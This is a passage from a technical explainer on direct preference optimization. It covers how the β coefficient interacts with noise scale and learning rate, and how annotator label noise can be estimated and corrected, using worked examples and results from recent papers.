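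It may seem odd that noisier annotators call for a lower β, when the rule λ = c/ρ raises λ as noise increases. But noise does two things. It pulls recorded preferences towards 50%, which s captures, and it makes the estimated gaps less accurate, which ρ captures. Together they give β = c/(ρs). Suppose c is 0.05, quality has variance 1, and s doubles from 1 to 2 while the number of labels stays the same. For close comparisons, the error in an estimated gap roughly doubles, so its variance quadruples. If the error variance rises from 0.25 to 1, ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and λ rises from 0.0625 to 0.1, but β falls from 0.0625 to 0.05. (Reversed labels need a separate noise model, because s alone cannot explain errors on very easy pairs.)

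### Giving reward a unit

To separate λ from s, a team needs either a convention or information from outside the comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds labels that record whether a response, judged by itself, clears a lower and a higher quality bar. Suppose the bars are at 3 and 5 points, and a response clears the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time. If the noise is normally distributed, the bars are one standard deviation below and above the response's average quality, so the average is 4 points and the standard deviation is 1 point. In theory the method works with any source of labels, but the paper's labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the unit came from those scorers.

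Ratings of how strongly an annotator prefers a response are of limited use for fixing the scales. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, convert such ratings into required reward margins. They prove that the margins determine a prompt's noise scale only if they cannot all be reproduced as differences between numbers assigned to the responses. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces them, and the scale stays undetermined. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, no such numbers exist and the scale has a unique value. The theorem also assumes exact scores for each comparison, which labels do not provide. One comparison per prompt is never enough to determine the scale, and most prompts in their training data have only one.

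Setting the scale by convention takes no extra work. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much weight a user puts on each of several rewards, and faces the same ambiguity between the size of the weights and the noise scale. It standardizes each reward and requires the weights to sum to one. With a single reward, the simplest convention is DPO's, s = 1, and the team then has to express c in noise scales per nat. At c = 0.05, one nat of divergence must produce an improvement that annotators would prefer 51.2% of the time. The drawback is that the unit depends on the annotators, so the team must convert c whenever the annotators change.

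Setting s = 1 also assumes that one noise scale fits every annotator and prompt. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by giving β a probability distribution, as economists do in mixed-logit models of consumer choice. The loss averages the preference probability over this distribution, and training fits the distribution along with the policy. If β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, a margin of 20 nats gives a preference probability of 84%, compared with 88% at a fixed β of 0.1.

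The results depend on the distribution chosen for β. On PRISM, a dataset built to capture differences in values, ordinary DPO gave Pythia-2.8B a 51% win rate against its supervised starting point, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. A lognormal distribution for β raised this to 60% and a gamma distribution to 62%. But on Anthropic's HH dataset, the gamma version cut the win rate from 69% to 58%, while the lognormal version raised it by about two points. The comparison tested ordinary DPO only at β = 0.1, so some of the gains may come from a better average β rather than from its spread.

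Imai and colleagues also treat the learned variance of β as a measure of how much annotators differ in the strength of their preferences. But multiplying every β by some factor and dividing every margin by the same factor leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data determine only the spread of β relative to its mean. HH had both a lower variance and a lower mean than PRISM, which makes the variances hard to compare.

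### How β changes the step size

*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), an experimental study of DPO, treats a larger β as stronger pressure to follow preferences. Reading β as λ/s implies the opposite, because with a larger β a smaller margin is enough to express the same preference. The λ/s reading is right for the endpoint of training, but a larger β does push harder early in training.

The reason is in the gradient. Differentiating the loss −log σ(βΔ) with respect to the margin gives

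$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so Δ is zero and the slope has size β/2. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each update is the gradient times the learning rate, halving β halves the first update. Kruzhilov measured initial gradients over a twentyfold range of β and found that they were proportional to β within about 2%.

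To see how far policies actually move, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with SGD on about 36,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. The learning rate stayed at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the batch size at 24 while β varied. These are some of the results, each from the epoch at which the run best fitted held-out preferences:

| β | KL from reference (nats per token) | Mean margin on held-out pairs (nats) |
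|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

Divergence from the reference rose as β fell from 0.3 to 0.0025, then collapsed at smaller values. The run at β = 0.0005 stayed closer to the reference than the run at 0.04, although its coefficient was 80 times smaller. Divergence would have kept rising if β set only the strength of the penalty.

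Kruzhilov explains the pattern with a stopping tolerance τ, the size of slope below which further updates hardly matter because of noise, a decaying learning rate or the end of training. Setting the slope equal to τ gives the margin at which a pair stops moving:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

When β is below 2τ, the slope starts below the tolerance, so the policy hardly moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above this range, the margin rises with β to a maximum at β ≈ 4.6τ and then falls, because a larger β fits the labels with a smaller margin. The peak in the HelpSteer3 runs, at a β between 0.0025 and 0.003, implies a τ of about 0.0006 and a dead zone below 0.0012.

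The formula describes the shape of the curve better than its height. At β = 0.0025 it predicts a margin of 429 nats, nearly three times the observed mean, partly because it describes a single pair, not an average over many. The dead zone also has no sharp edge, since the run at 0.001 still moved 0.35 nats per token. Because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, the close fit isn't a test on new data.

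The tolerance depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's model, with the noise floor unchanged, halving the learning rate doubles τ and moves the peak from about 0.00275 to 0.0055. A β copied from another team's recipe may therefore give a very different divergence if the learning rate or optimizer differs.

### Equal losses, different policies

DPO's loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ, so validation loss does not reveal the problem. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and one of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31.

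Kruzhilov produced such a pair of runs on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, by doubling β from 0.01 to 0.02 and halving the learning rate. After six epochs, the validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but the divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token. The policy with the lower divergence had a length-corrected win rate of 62% on AlpacaEval 2, against 49% for the other. This benchmark compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, and the judge here was a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A similar pair on HelpSteer3 had almost equal losses and a tenfold difference in divergence. The losses matched less closely on the noisier HH data, so offsetting a change in β with the learning rate does not guarantee equal losses.

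*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy on held-out pairs avoids the scaling problem. Accuracy measures how often the policy orders a pair correctly, so it can be compared across runs with different β. But multiplying every margin by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, so accuracy cannot show how far a policy has moved.

### Separating β from the learning rate

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant, which gives a function called the centered softplus:

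$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centered}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

This loss has the same minimizing policy as before, but its slope is now −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. The stopping margin becomes (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), so halving β always doubles it, and the dead zone and peak disappear. The loss values also distinguish runs that look alike under ordinary DPO. In one pair of runs, the final training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, which has no minimum, and Kruzhilov found training less stable at exactly β = 0.

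The new loss lets a team change β without also changing the step size, but it does not produce a better model. Under SGD, it is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a different learning rate, and in eight paired runs on HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov found no significant difference in benchmark scores.

Teams that train with AdamW may never notice the dead zone, because the optimizer divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and a factor of β in both cancels. The cancellation fails only when gradients become as small as the constant that AdamW adds to the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov estimates that early updates shrink by half at a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. But AdamW corrects only the step size, so losses at different values of β still can't be compared, and the divergence a run reaches still depends on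 the learning rate and the length of training.

### Comparing runs by KL

Before tuning, a team should fix the unit of reward and record it. If it uses a separate reward model, it can divide the scores by their typical standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. It must then divide λ by the same number. For example, a λ of 0.05 on a proxy with a standard deviation of 2.5 gives the same optimal policy as a λ of 0.02 on the standardized proxy. In DPO, the team can set s = 1 and express c in units of the noise scale.

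It should also log each run's KL divergence. Kruzhilov estimated it by sampling eight responses from the trained policy for each of 256 held-out prompts and averaging log(π/π_ref). Such estimates are noisy near the reference, and one of them came out slightly negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. The log should give divergence per response as well as per token, because c applies to the divergence of the whole response. At the peak of the HelpSteer3 sweep, where the divergence was one nat per token, a 200-token answer would diverge by roughly 200 nats. With c at 0.05 noise scales, quality would have to rise by 10 noise scales to offset the penalty.

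Plotting quality against achieved KL then puts runs with different coefficients, optimizers and learning rates on one axis. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares methods this way for models trained on HH with β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. If two runs reach the same KL but one produces better answers, the difference must come from something other than distance, such as the direction the policy moved. The plot is especially useful when a team varies two settings at once. Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates with each of four values of β, and several of the 16 runs in such a grid may end up equally far from the reference despite different coefficients.

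## Estimating label noise without true labels

With the units fixed, the team still needs to know how noisy its labels are. The natural place to look is the 2,000 comparisons that two annotators both labeled, where they agreed 68% of the time. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks the worse one with probability ε, the noise rate. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

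$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

An agreement rate of 0.68 gives ε = 0.20. The equation has a second solution, 0.80, but that would mean annotators usually choose the worse answer. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.010 for the agreement rate and 0.009 for ε. It therefore seems that 20% of the labels are wrong, give or take two percentage points.

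That precision is misleading. Suppose instead that nobody ever slips, but the answers are close enough that an annotator prefers the better one with probability 0.8 on every pair. Agreement is again 68%. It is also 68% for some mixtures, such as a 10% slip rate with a true preference of 87.5%, and for a dataset in which everyone prefers the same answer on 36% of pairs and the other 64% are coin tosses. Ten labels per pair would identify that last case, since the votes would be either unanimous or roughly even. No number of labels of the same kind would separate the others, because in each of them every label independently favors the better answer 80% of the time.

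Whether disagreement comes from slips or close calls matters for λ. If A wins 75% of the recorded votes on a pair and nobody slips, the gap between the answers is 1.1 noise scales. If a fifth of all labels are slips, the underlying preference for A is (0.75 − 0.2)/0.6, or 92%, and the gap is 2.4. Correcting for slips on this pair has the same effect on the policy as dividing λ by 2.2, and for closer pairs the factor is still at least 1.7. A team that mistakes close calls for slips therefore weakens its KL penalty without changing λ. Because halving the right λ does more harm than doubling it, a team that corrects for slips should worry more about overestimating ε than underestimating it.

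### Separating slips from close calls

The team can test for slips by mixing in pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct reply and one that is off topic. Labelers can still slip on these pairs, but none of them are close calls. Agreement near 100% on them would mean that the disagreement elsewhere comes from close calls or differing tastes, while agreement near 68% would point to slips.

The team can also show an annotator the same pair twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) compares this with the usual practice of having an expert check a sample of labels. In the paper's model, an annotator considers a pair properly with probability h and otherwise guesses. A guess is wrong half the time, so guessing produces a noise rate of (1 − h)/2, and a rate of 20% corresponds to h = 0.6.

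Expert checks work badly on close comparisons. An annotator agrees with the expert with probability (1 + ch)/2, where h runs from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone fully attentive, and c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½) over the pairs checked. Here p is the share of people who prefer the first answer, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.9 on every pair, c is 0.64, and a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time, against 50% for a guesser. If both are 0.6, the attentive annotator agrees only 52% of the time, and it would take thousands of checks to distinguish them from a guesser. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any expert check could achieve on four real preference datasets. On three of them, where most pairs are close calls, even an ideally informed expert would need between 100 and 500 samples per annotator.

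An annotator who sees a pair twice gives the same answer with probability ½ + h(1 − δ)/2, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator changes their mind. Since c has dropped out, differences between the annotator and the expert no longer matter. (The formula treats a lapse as affecting both showings. If attention lapses separately each time, h should be squared.)

Suppose the team's annotators repeat their own choices on 95% of pairs but agree with each other on only 68%. Independent slips could then flip fewer than 3% of labels, so most of the disagreement would be a stable difference of opinion. If they repeat their own choices on only 68% of pairs, the noise lies within each person, and it could come from carelessness or from having no preference between the answers. High consistency doesn't prove that annotators are careful, because someone who always picks the longer answer without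 reading either one would be perfectly consistent.

### Agreement rates in practice

Agreement varies widely with the task. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026), ten researchers compared the electronic properties of crystals, and pairs of them agreed 86.5% of the time on average. If all their disagreement came from independent mistakes, the noise rate would be 7%.

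Figures for language-model data are usually worse. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) cites evidence that often between 20% and 40% of preference pairs are corrupted or inconsistent. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports of over 25% inconsistent feedback in Anthropic's HH dataset. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) puts agreement among crowdworkers at about 60% to 70%, citing earlier papers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the formula for independent slips, that range implies noise rates of 18% to 28%, close to the published figures for inconsistent labels. But "inconsistent" covers close calls and split opinions as well as slips, so a team should not put such a figure into a formula that takes the rate of reversed labels.

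Wang and colleagues also looked for individual bad labels in HH. They trained ten reward models on the data and, for each pair, averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asks how to study for a test, and the label marks "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of advice. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on validation labels, so many of those labels conflict with the rest of the dataset. On validation data, GPT-4's choices matched 16% of the 500 labels with the lowest gaps and 96% of the 500 with the highest. This is good evidence that the score gap identifies unusual labels, but weaker evidence that they are wrong, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share a bias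 toward fuller answers.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Two annotators provide only one agreement rate, which cannot determine two error rates. The team's 68% fits two people who are each right 80% of the time, but it also fits one who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 70%. Adding a third annotator makes it possible to estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any true labels. If errors are independent, twice the agreement rate minus one equals (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the two annotators' accuracies. Three annotators give three such equations in three unknowns. For example, agreement rates of 66%, 58% and 54% imply accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%, provided that annotators do better than chance.

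The Dawid–Skene algorithm, published in 1979, extends this idea to any number of annotators, who need not all label the same pairs. It uses expectation–maximization, alternating between guessing the hidden true labels and re-estimating the parameters that depend on them.

The algorithm starts from an initial estimate, such as the share of votes for each answer. In the expectation step, it combines the votes on each pair, giving more weight to annotators whose current estimated accuracy is higher. Suppose the first of the three annotators above prefers A and the other two prefer B. These votes have probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if B is. With no prior reason to favor either answer, the probability that A is better is 0.108/0.150 = 0.72, even though most of the annotators preferred B.

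In the maximization step, each annotator's new accuracy is the average probability that their labels were right. This pair adds 0.72 of a correct label to the first annotator's total and 0.28 to each of the others. The new accuracies change the probabilities for every pair, and the two steps repeat until the values converge. Each round raises the likelihood of the observed votes or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at a local optimum, so it helps to run it from several starting points.

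Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the algorithm to preference data in which annotators can also declare a tie. A single accuracy is then too crude, because some people call ties far more readily than others. Each annotator j instead has a 3 × 3 table C⁽ʲ⁾, whose entry for row t and column k is the probability of recording k when the truth is t. If f_t is the overall frequency of true label t, the expectation step becomes

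$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{f_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} f_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

where T_i is the true label of pair i and y_ij is the label from annotator j. Huang and colleagues then average the diagonal of each table to get one accuracy per annotator. (They call it "reliability", but it is a different quantity from ρ.)

On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the average accuracy was 0.646, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three outcomes. A few annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Shrinking the estimates towards the group average reduces this problem. On HelpSteer2, the average was 0.617. That dataset doesn't identify annotators, so labels were grouped by their position in the record, and each "annotator" may be a mixture of people.

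When every vote counted equally, 12% of pairs were ties in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Dawid–Skene raised the share to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from pairs in which neither response was really better.

Removing those pairs and giving less weight to contested ones improved DPO training of Llama-3-8B on MultiPref. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and most of the gain disappeared without the accuracy estimates. Qwen2.5-7B gained only about one point, and its score on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, fell slightly. These results suggest that the estimates are useful, but a higher win rate does not prove that any particular estimate is correct.

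### When each pair has a single label

Of the team's 20,000 comparisons, 18,000 have only one label, so there are no other votes to compare it with. RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses the model in training as the second opinion. If the model gives the recorded preference probability p, and the annotator's current accuracy is a, the label is correct with probability

$$w = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

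For an annotator with accuracy 0.9, w is 0.99 when the model agrees strongly (p = 0.9), 0.5 when it disagrees equally strongly (p = 0.1), and 0.08 when p is 0.01. The annotator's new accuracy estimate is the average w over their labels. Training then uses w as a weight, so labels with w below one half push the policy against the annotator's choice.

In one low-scoring example, the prompt asked for only a category number. Both answers gave the right number, but the rejected one added a short explanation, while the chosen one added a series of invented exercises. RE-PO estimated a probability of under 4% that this label was correct, which seems reasonable.

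Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated accuracies converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities are exactly right. In practice, those probabilities come from a policy that is learning from the same labels. They tested the estimates by treating GPT-4o's preferences as the truth and reversing known shares of the labels at random, and the estimates followed the true accuracy closely. But the method assumes random errors, so this test is little evidence of how it would perform with annotators who share a bias.

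On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%, and gains were similar under a different judge model. Most of its estimates of annotator accuracy were close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones. The same 227 annotators averaged 0.646 in the Dawid–Skene analysis. The difference comes partly from counting ties as a third outcome and partly from comparing annotators with a model rather than with one another. RE-PO's estimates also depend on the initial accuracy. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 moved the main cluster closer to 1, though the low tail remained. RE-PO therefore seems better at identifying unusual annotators than at measuring how often annotators err.

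#### Fitting one noise rate

A simpler approach ignores who labeled what and estimates a single ε. If p is the probability that a reward model gives the recorded label before any reversals, the probability after reversals is

$$q = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Suppose the reward model assigns p = 0.99 to a group of pairs, but only 90% of the labels match. Solving for ε gives about 9%. When p is 0.5, q is 0.5 for any ε, so only pairs with a clear favorite help estimate ε.

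The fit must use comparisons that the reward model did not train on. A large model can fit its training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, which would make ε look too small. The fit must also estimate the noise scale together with ε, because both kinds of noise pull label probabilities towards 50%. The noise scale controls how quickly agreement between the labels and the model rises as the reward gap widens, while ε limits that agreement to 1 − ε. If the reward model is confidently wrong about some pairs, this limit also falls, and the estimate of ε then includes the model's errors as well as the annotators'.

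Reversed labels can also distort the reward model, because ordinary DPO gives the most weight to labels with the lowest probability p under the policy. Fujisawa and colleagues replace the DPO loss with one based on the Hölder divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's weight by p^γ, where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1, the weight of a label with p = 0.01 falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, while that of a label with p = 0.9 falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. They prove that a reversed label's influence vanishes as the label becomes less probable, and that ordinary DPO and four of its variants lack this property.

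The same scores can be used to estimate how much of the data is contaminated. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, compare the average of p^γ over the observed labels with the average expected if every label came from the fitted model. Labels to which the model assigns very low probability add almost nothing to the observed average, so the percentage by which it falls below the expected average estimates their share of the data.

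For preferences, the estimate of label noise can be too low because a reversed label on a close call is plausible. In the paper's formula with γ = 1, a true noise rate of 10% produces an estimate of 9% if people prefer the better answer 95% of the time, but only 5% if they prefer it 80% of the time. The estimate is zero when people choose each answer equally often. The equation for q avoids this underestimate because it explicitly accounts for how plausible a reversed label is, and a team can use it together with a Hölder score.

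### Comparing answers from two known models

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose collecting the labels differently. Chat services sometimes show users two answers and ask which is better, but nobody checks whether users read them. If the answers come from two models, and model A is known to write the better answer with probability μ, then a user's choices reveal their attentiveness h:

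$$P(\text{choose A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + h\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With μ = 0.9, a fully attentive user should choose A in about 45 of 50 comparisons, and a user who clicks at random should choose it in about 25. The method needs only a count of each user's choices.

Estimating a user's attentiveness requires μ. A user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or attentive a fifth of the time if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few tens of samples. That is enough to rank users by attentiveness, but not to measure how attentive each one is. If 50 expert labels put μ at 0.74, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.86, and the attentiveness of a user who chooses A 62% of the time could be anywhere from a third to 1.

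The experiments used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and a reward model generated the attentive users' choices. When the two models were equally good, the method could not identify careless users, and dropping the lowest-ranked fifth of users left the trained model's win rate at 59%. With μ = 0.74, dropping the lowest-ranked fifth raised the win rate from 60% to 64%, compared with 67% for a filter that used the users' true attentiveness. The design also assumes that all users would prefer A equally often if they paid attention, so someone who carefully chooses B's shorter answers would rank as low as someone who clicks at random, or lower.

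### A test case from materials science

Okabe and colleagues applied the equation for q to real expert judgments, and they also had a separate score to compare the experts with, which preference datasets usually lack. They wanted a generative model to propose crystals with flat bands, which are electron energy levels that barely change with momentum. Electrons fill the available states up to an energy called the Fermi level, and when a flat band lies near that level, electrons interact more strongly, which can lead to superconductivity or magnetism. The score is the width of the flattest band that stays within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level over at least half of a standard path through the possible momenta. Experts judged flatness by eye from diagrams of the bands.

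Ten experts compared the same 200 pairs so that the researchers could study how people disagree. A separate training set had 3,504 votes on 2,953 pairs, most with a single vote. To estimate the noise rate ε, the researchers split the training pairs into five groups, fitted a reward model to four of them, and calculated reward gaps on the fifth. They then estimated ε and the noise scale together from those gaps, using a Hölder score with γ = 0.3. The estimate of ε was 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. Because 21% of the votes went against the reward model's scores, treating those scores as the truth would have led to the conclusion that about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

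#### How far to trust the 5%

To check the estimator, the researchers labeled 2,714 pairs by the score itself and reversed a known share at random.

| Share reversed | Estimate with exact gaps | Estimate with approximate gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

Estimates from the exact gaps had a typical error of four percentage points, which is large relative to an estimate of 5% but small relative to the 16-point difference between 5% and 21%. The approximate gaps come from a shortcut that is standard for diffusion models, the type of generator used here, because their output probabilities are hard to compute. On the expert labels, the shortcut would have given 20% instead of 5%. Language models do not need this shortcut, since their log-probabilities can be calculated directly. But the table shows that poorly measured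 reward gaps can be mistaken for bad labels.

#### Experts who err together

If reversed labels explain so little, the experts must have disagreed with the score for some other reason. If two experts each disagreed with the score on 20% of comparisons, and did so independently, they would disagree with each other on 32%. For 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the observed disagreement was lower than this kind of calculation predicts, so the experts tended to disagree with the score on the same comparisons.

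Shared difficulty could produce the same pattern, since everyone makes more mistakes on hard comparisons. Okabe and colleagues therefore grouped comparisons by how far apart the two scores were and repeated the calculation within groups. Disagreement was still at least 7.5 percentage points lower than predicted. They then simulated experts who found some comparisons hard but shared no criterion of their own. The simulated shortfall averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5 in 400 runs. A count of 44 out of 45 occurred in 4–9% of runs, so the count is weaker evidence than the size of the shortfall.

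The pattern is clearest in six comparisons, where at least eight experts expressed a preference and at most a fifth of those experts agreed with the score. The simulations averaged 0.48 such comparisons, and none produced more than four.

The paper concludes that the experts were applying a criterion that the score misses, and some evidence supports this. The score rejects the compound KCo₂As₂, but the reward model learned from the votes ranks it highly, and other researchers had already attributed its magnetic behavior to a flat band. A blinded rater also preferred crystals generated with the reward model's guidance in 65% of decided comparisons, though the rater was one of the paper's authors.

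The experts' shared criterion may have come partly from the task itself. They saw bands within 0.4 electronvolts of the Fermi level, a window twice as wide as the one the score uses, and the instructions for the training set were to favor wide flat regions isolated from other bands. A vision-language model given the same images and questions agreed with the expert majority on 25 of the 27 comparisons where the majority and the score disagreed. This makes random error an even less likely explanation, but the images could have misled the model and the experts in the same way.

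### When shared bias passes as truth

Without the score, nobody would have noticed that the experts had their own standard, because they agreed with one another and the estimated noise rate was low. They would have agreed just as much, and the estimate would have been just as low, if their shared standard had been wrong.

Every method in this section measures inconsistency between annotators, between one person's two answers, or between a label and a model trained on similar labels. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time, but two of them like long answers and often make the same mistakes. Those two agree on 84% of pairs, and each agrees with the third on 68%. From these rates, Dawid–Skene would estimate 91% accuracy for the two who share a bias and 72% for the third. It would then favor the biased pair's label over the independent annotator's when they disagreed.

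Held-out labels do not help detect a shared preference among labelers if the reward model has learned it too, because the labels then agree with the model's predictions and look clean. In the two-model design, if model A writes answers that are both better and longer, a user who chooses by length looks attentive.

For the team's own data, the 68% agreement sets only a lower limit on error. Whenever two annotators disagree about a pair that has a better answer, one of them is wrong, so 32% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 16%. If their errors are independent, the rate is 20%. If a shared bias also leads both annotators to usually favor the worse answer on a quarter of pairs, and each still departs independently from their usual choice 20% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs but are wrong on 35%. Such a bias lowers the proxy's reliability ρ, so λ should be larger, but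 the team could not work out how much larger from these labels alone.

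## Putting a noise estimate into training

Suppose the team with 20,000 comparisons settles on a noise rate ε of 20%. It can put that figure into the loss to correct all pairs at once. It can also treat pairs differently, by giving each one its own coefficient or by discounting and reversing labels that look wrong. Some of these methods let the policy move further from the reference and others hold it closer, so the team has to reconsider β when it chooses one.

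### Random flips hold the policy back

If 90% of people prefer response A in a pair and 20% of labels flip at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the recorded comparisons. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that under ordinary DPO, the reward gap that best fits the labels is the log-odds of the recorded share. The flips therefore reduce the gap from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 noise scales, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. At β = 0.1, the policy's target margin falls from 22 nats to 10.5.

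Random label flips thus act like a stronger KL penalty, because they shrink the learned reward gaps. Halving every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling λ, and if the policy stays close to the reference, it cuts the KL divergence between them to about a quarter. A team that trains with the ordinary loss and also raises λ because its labels are noisy adjusts for the noise twice.

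With 20% flips, gaps on close calls shrink by about 40%, and larger gaps shrink proportionally more. No response can win more than 80% of the recorded comparisons on average, so even a unanimous preference looks like a gap of only 1.39.

### Correcting the loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Let ℓ₊ be the DPO loss computed with the recorded order of a pair, and ℓ₋ the loss with the order reversed. The goal is to find weights a and b such that aℓ₊ + bℓ₋, averaged over the flips, equals the loss under the true label. A correct label, which has probability 1 − ε, contributes a times the true loss plus b times the reversed one. A flipped label swaps the two. The average is right if

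$$(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon) b = 0$$

Solving for a and b gives the robust DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ - \varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. If a policy's scaled margin βΔ is 2 in favor of the truly better response, its loss under the true label is 0.13. The corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is flipped, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the loss under the true label.

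Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the positive weights 1 − ε and ε instead. This is label smoothing: the training target for each recorded preference becomes 80% instead of 100%. Because ℓ₋ exceeds ℓ₊ by exactly the scaled margin, each method amounts to adding a straight line to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \ell_+ - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta\Delta, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = \ell_+ + \varepsilon\,\beta\Delta$$

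Robust DPO and conservative DPO change the weight of a label in opposite directions. If the policy already gives a recorded preference a probability of 99%, ordinary DPO gives that label a weight of 0.01 in the next update. Robust DPO raises the weight to 0.34, while conservative DPO lowers it to −0.19, which shrinks the margin. Conservative DPO's weight becomes negative when the probability passes 80%, so for a pair with one label its loss is lowest at a scaled margin of log 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, that is 13.9 nats of log-ratio.

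When flips have already split the recorded votes on a pair, smoothing shrinks the gap a second time. The table gives the gap, measured in noise scales, that each loss would fit with unlimited labels and 20% flips.

| True preference for A | Recorded share | Robust DPO | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
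| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 |

Robust DPO recovers the true gap in every row. On the 90% pair, ordinary DPO would reach the same margin if the team lowered β from 0.1 to 0.048, but that value would make the margin too large on the 60% pair and too small on the 99% pair.

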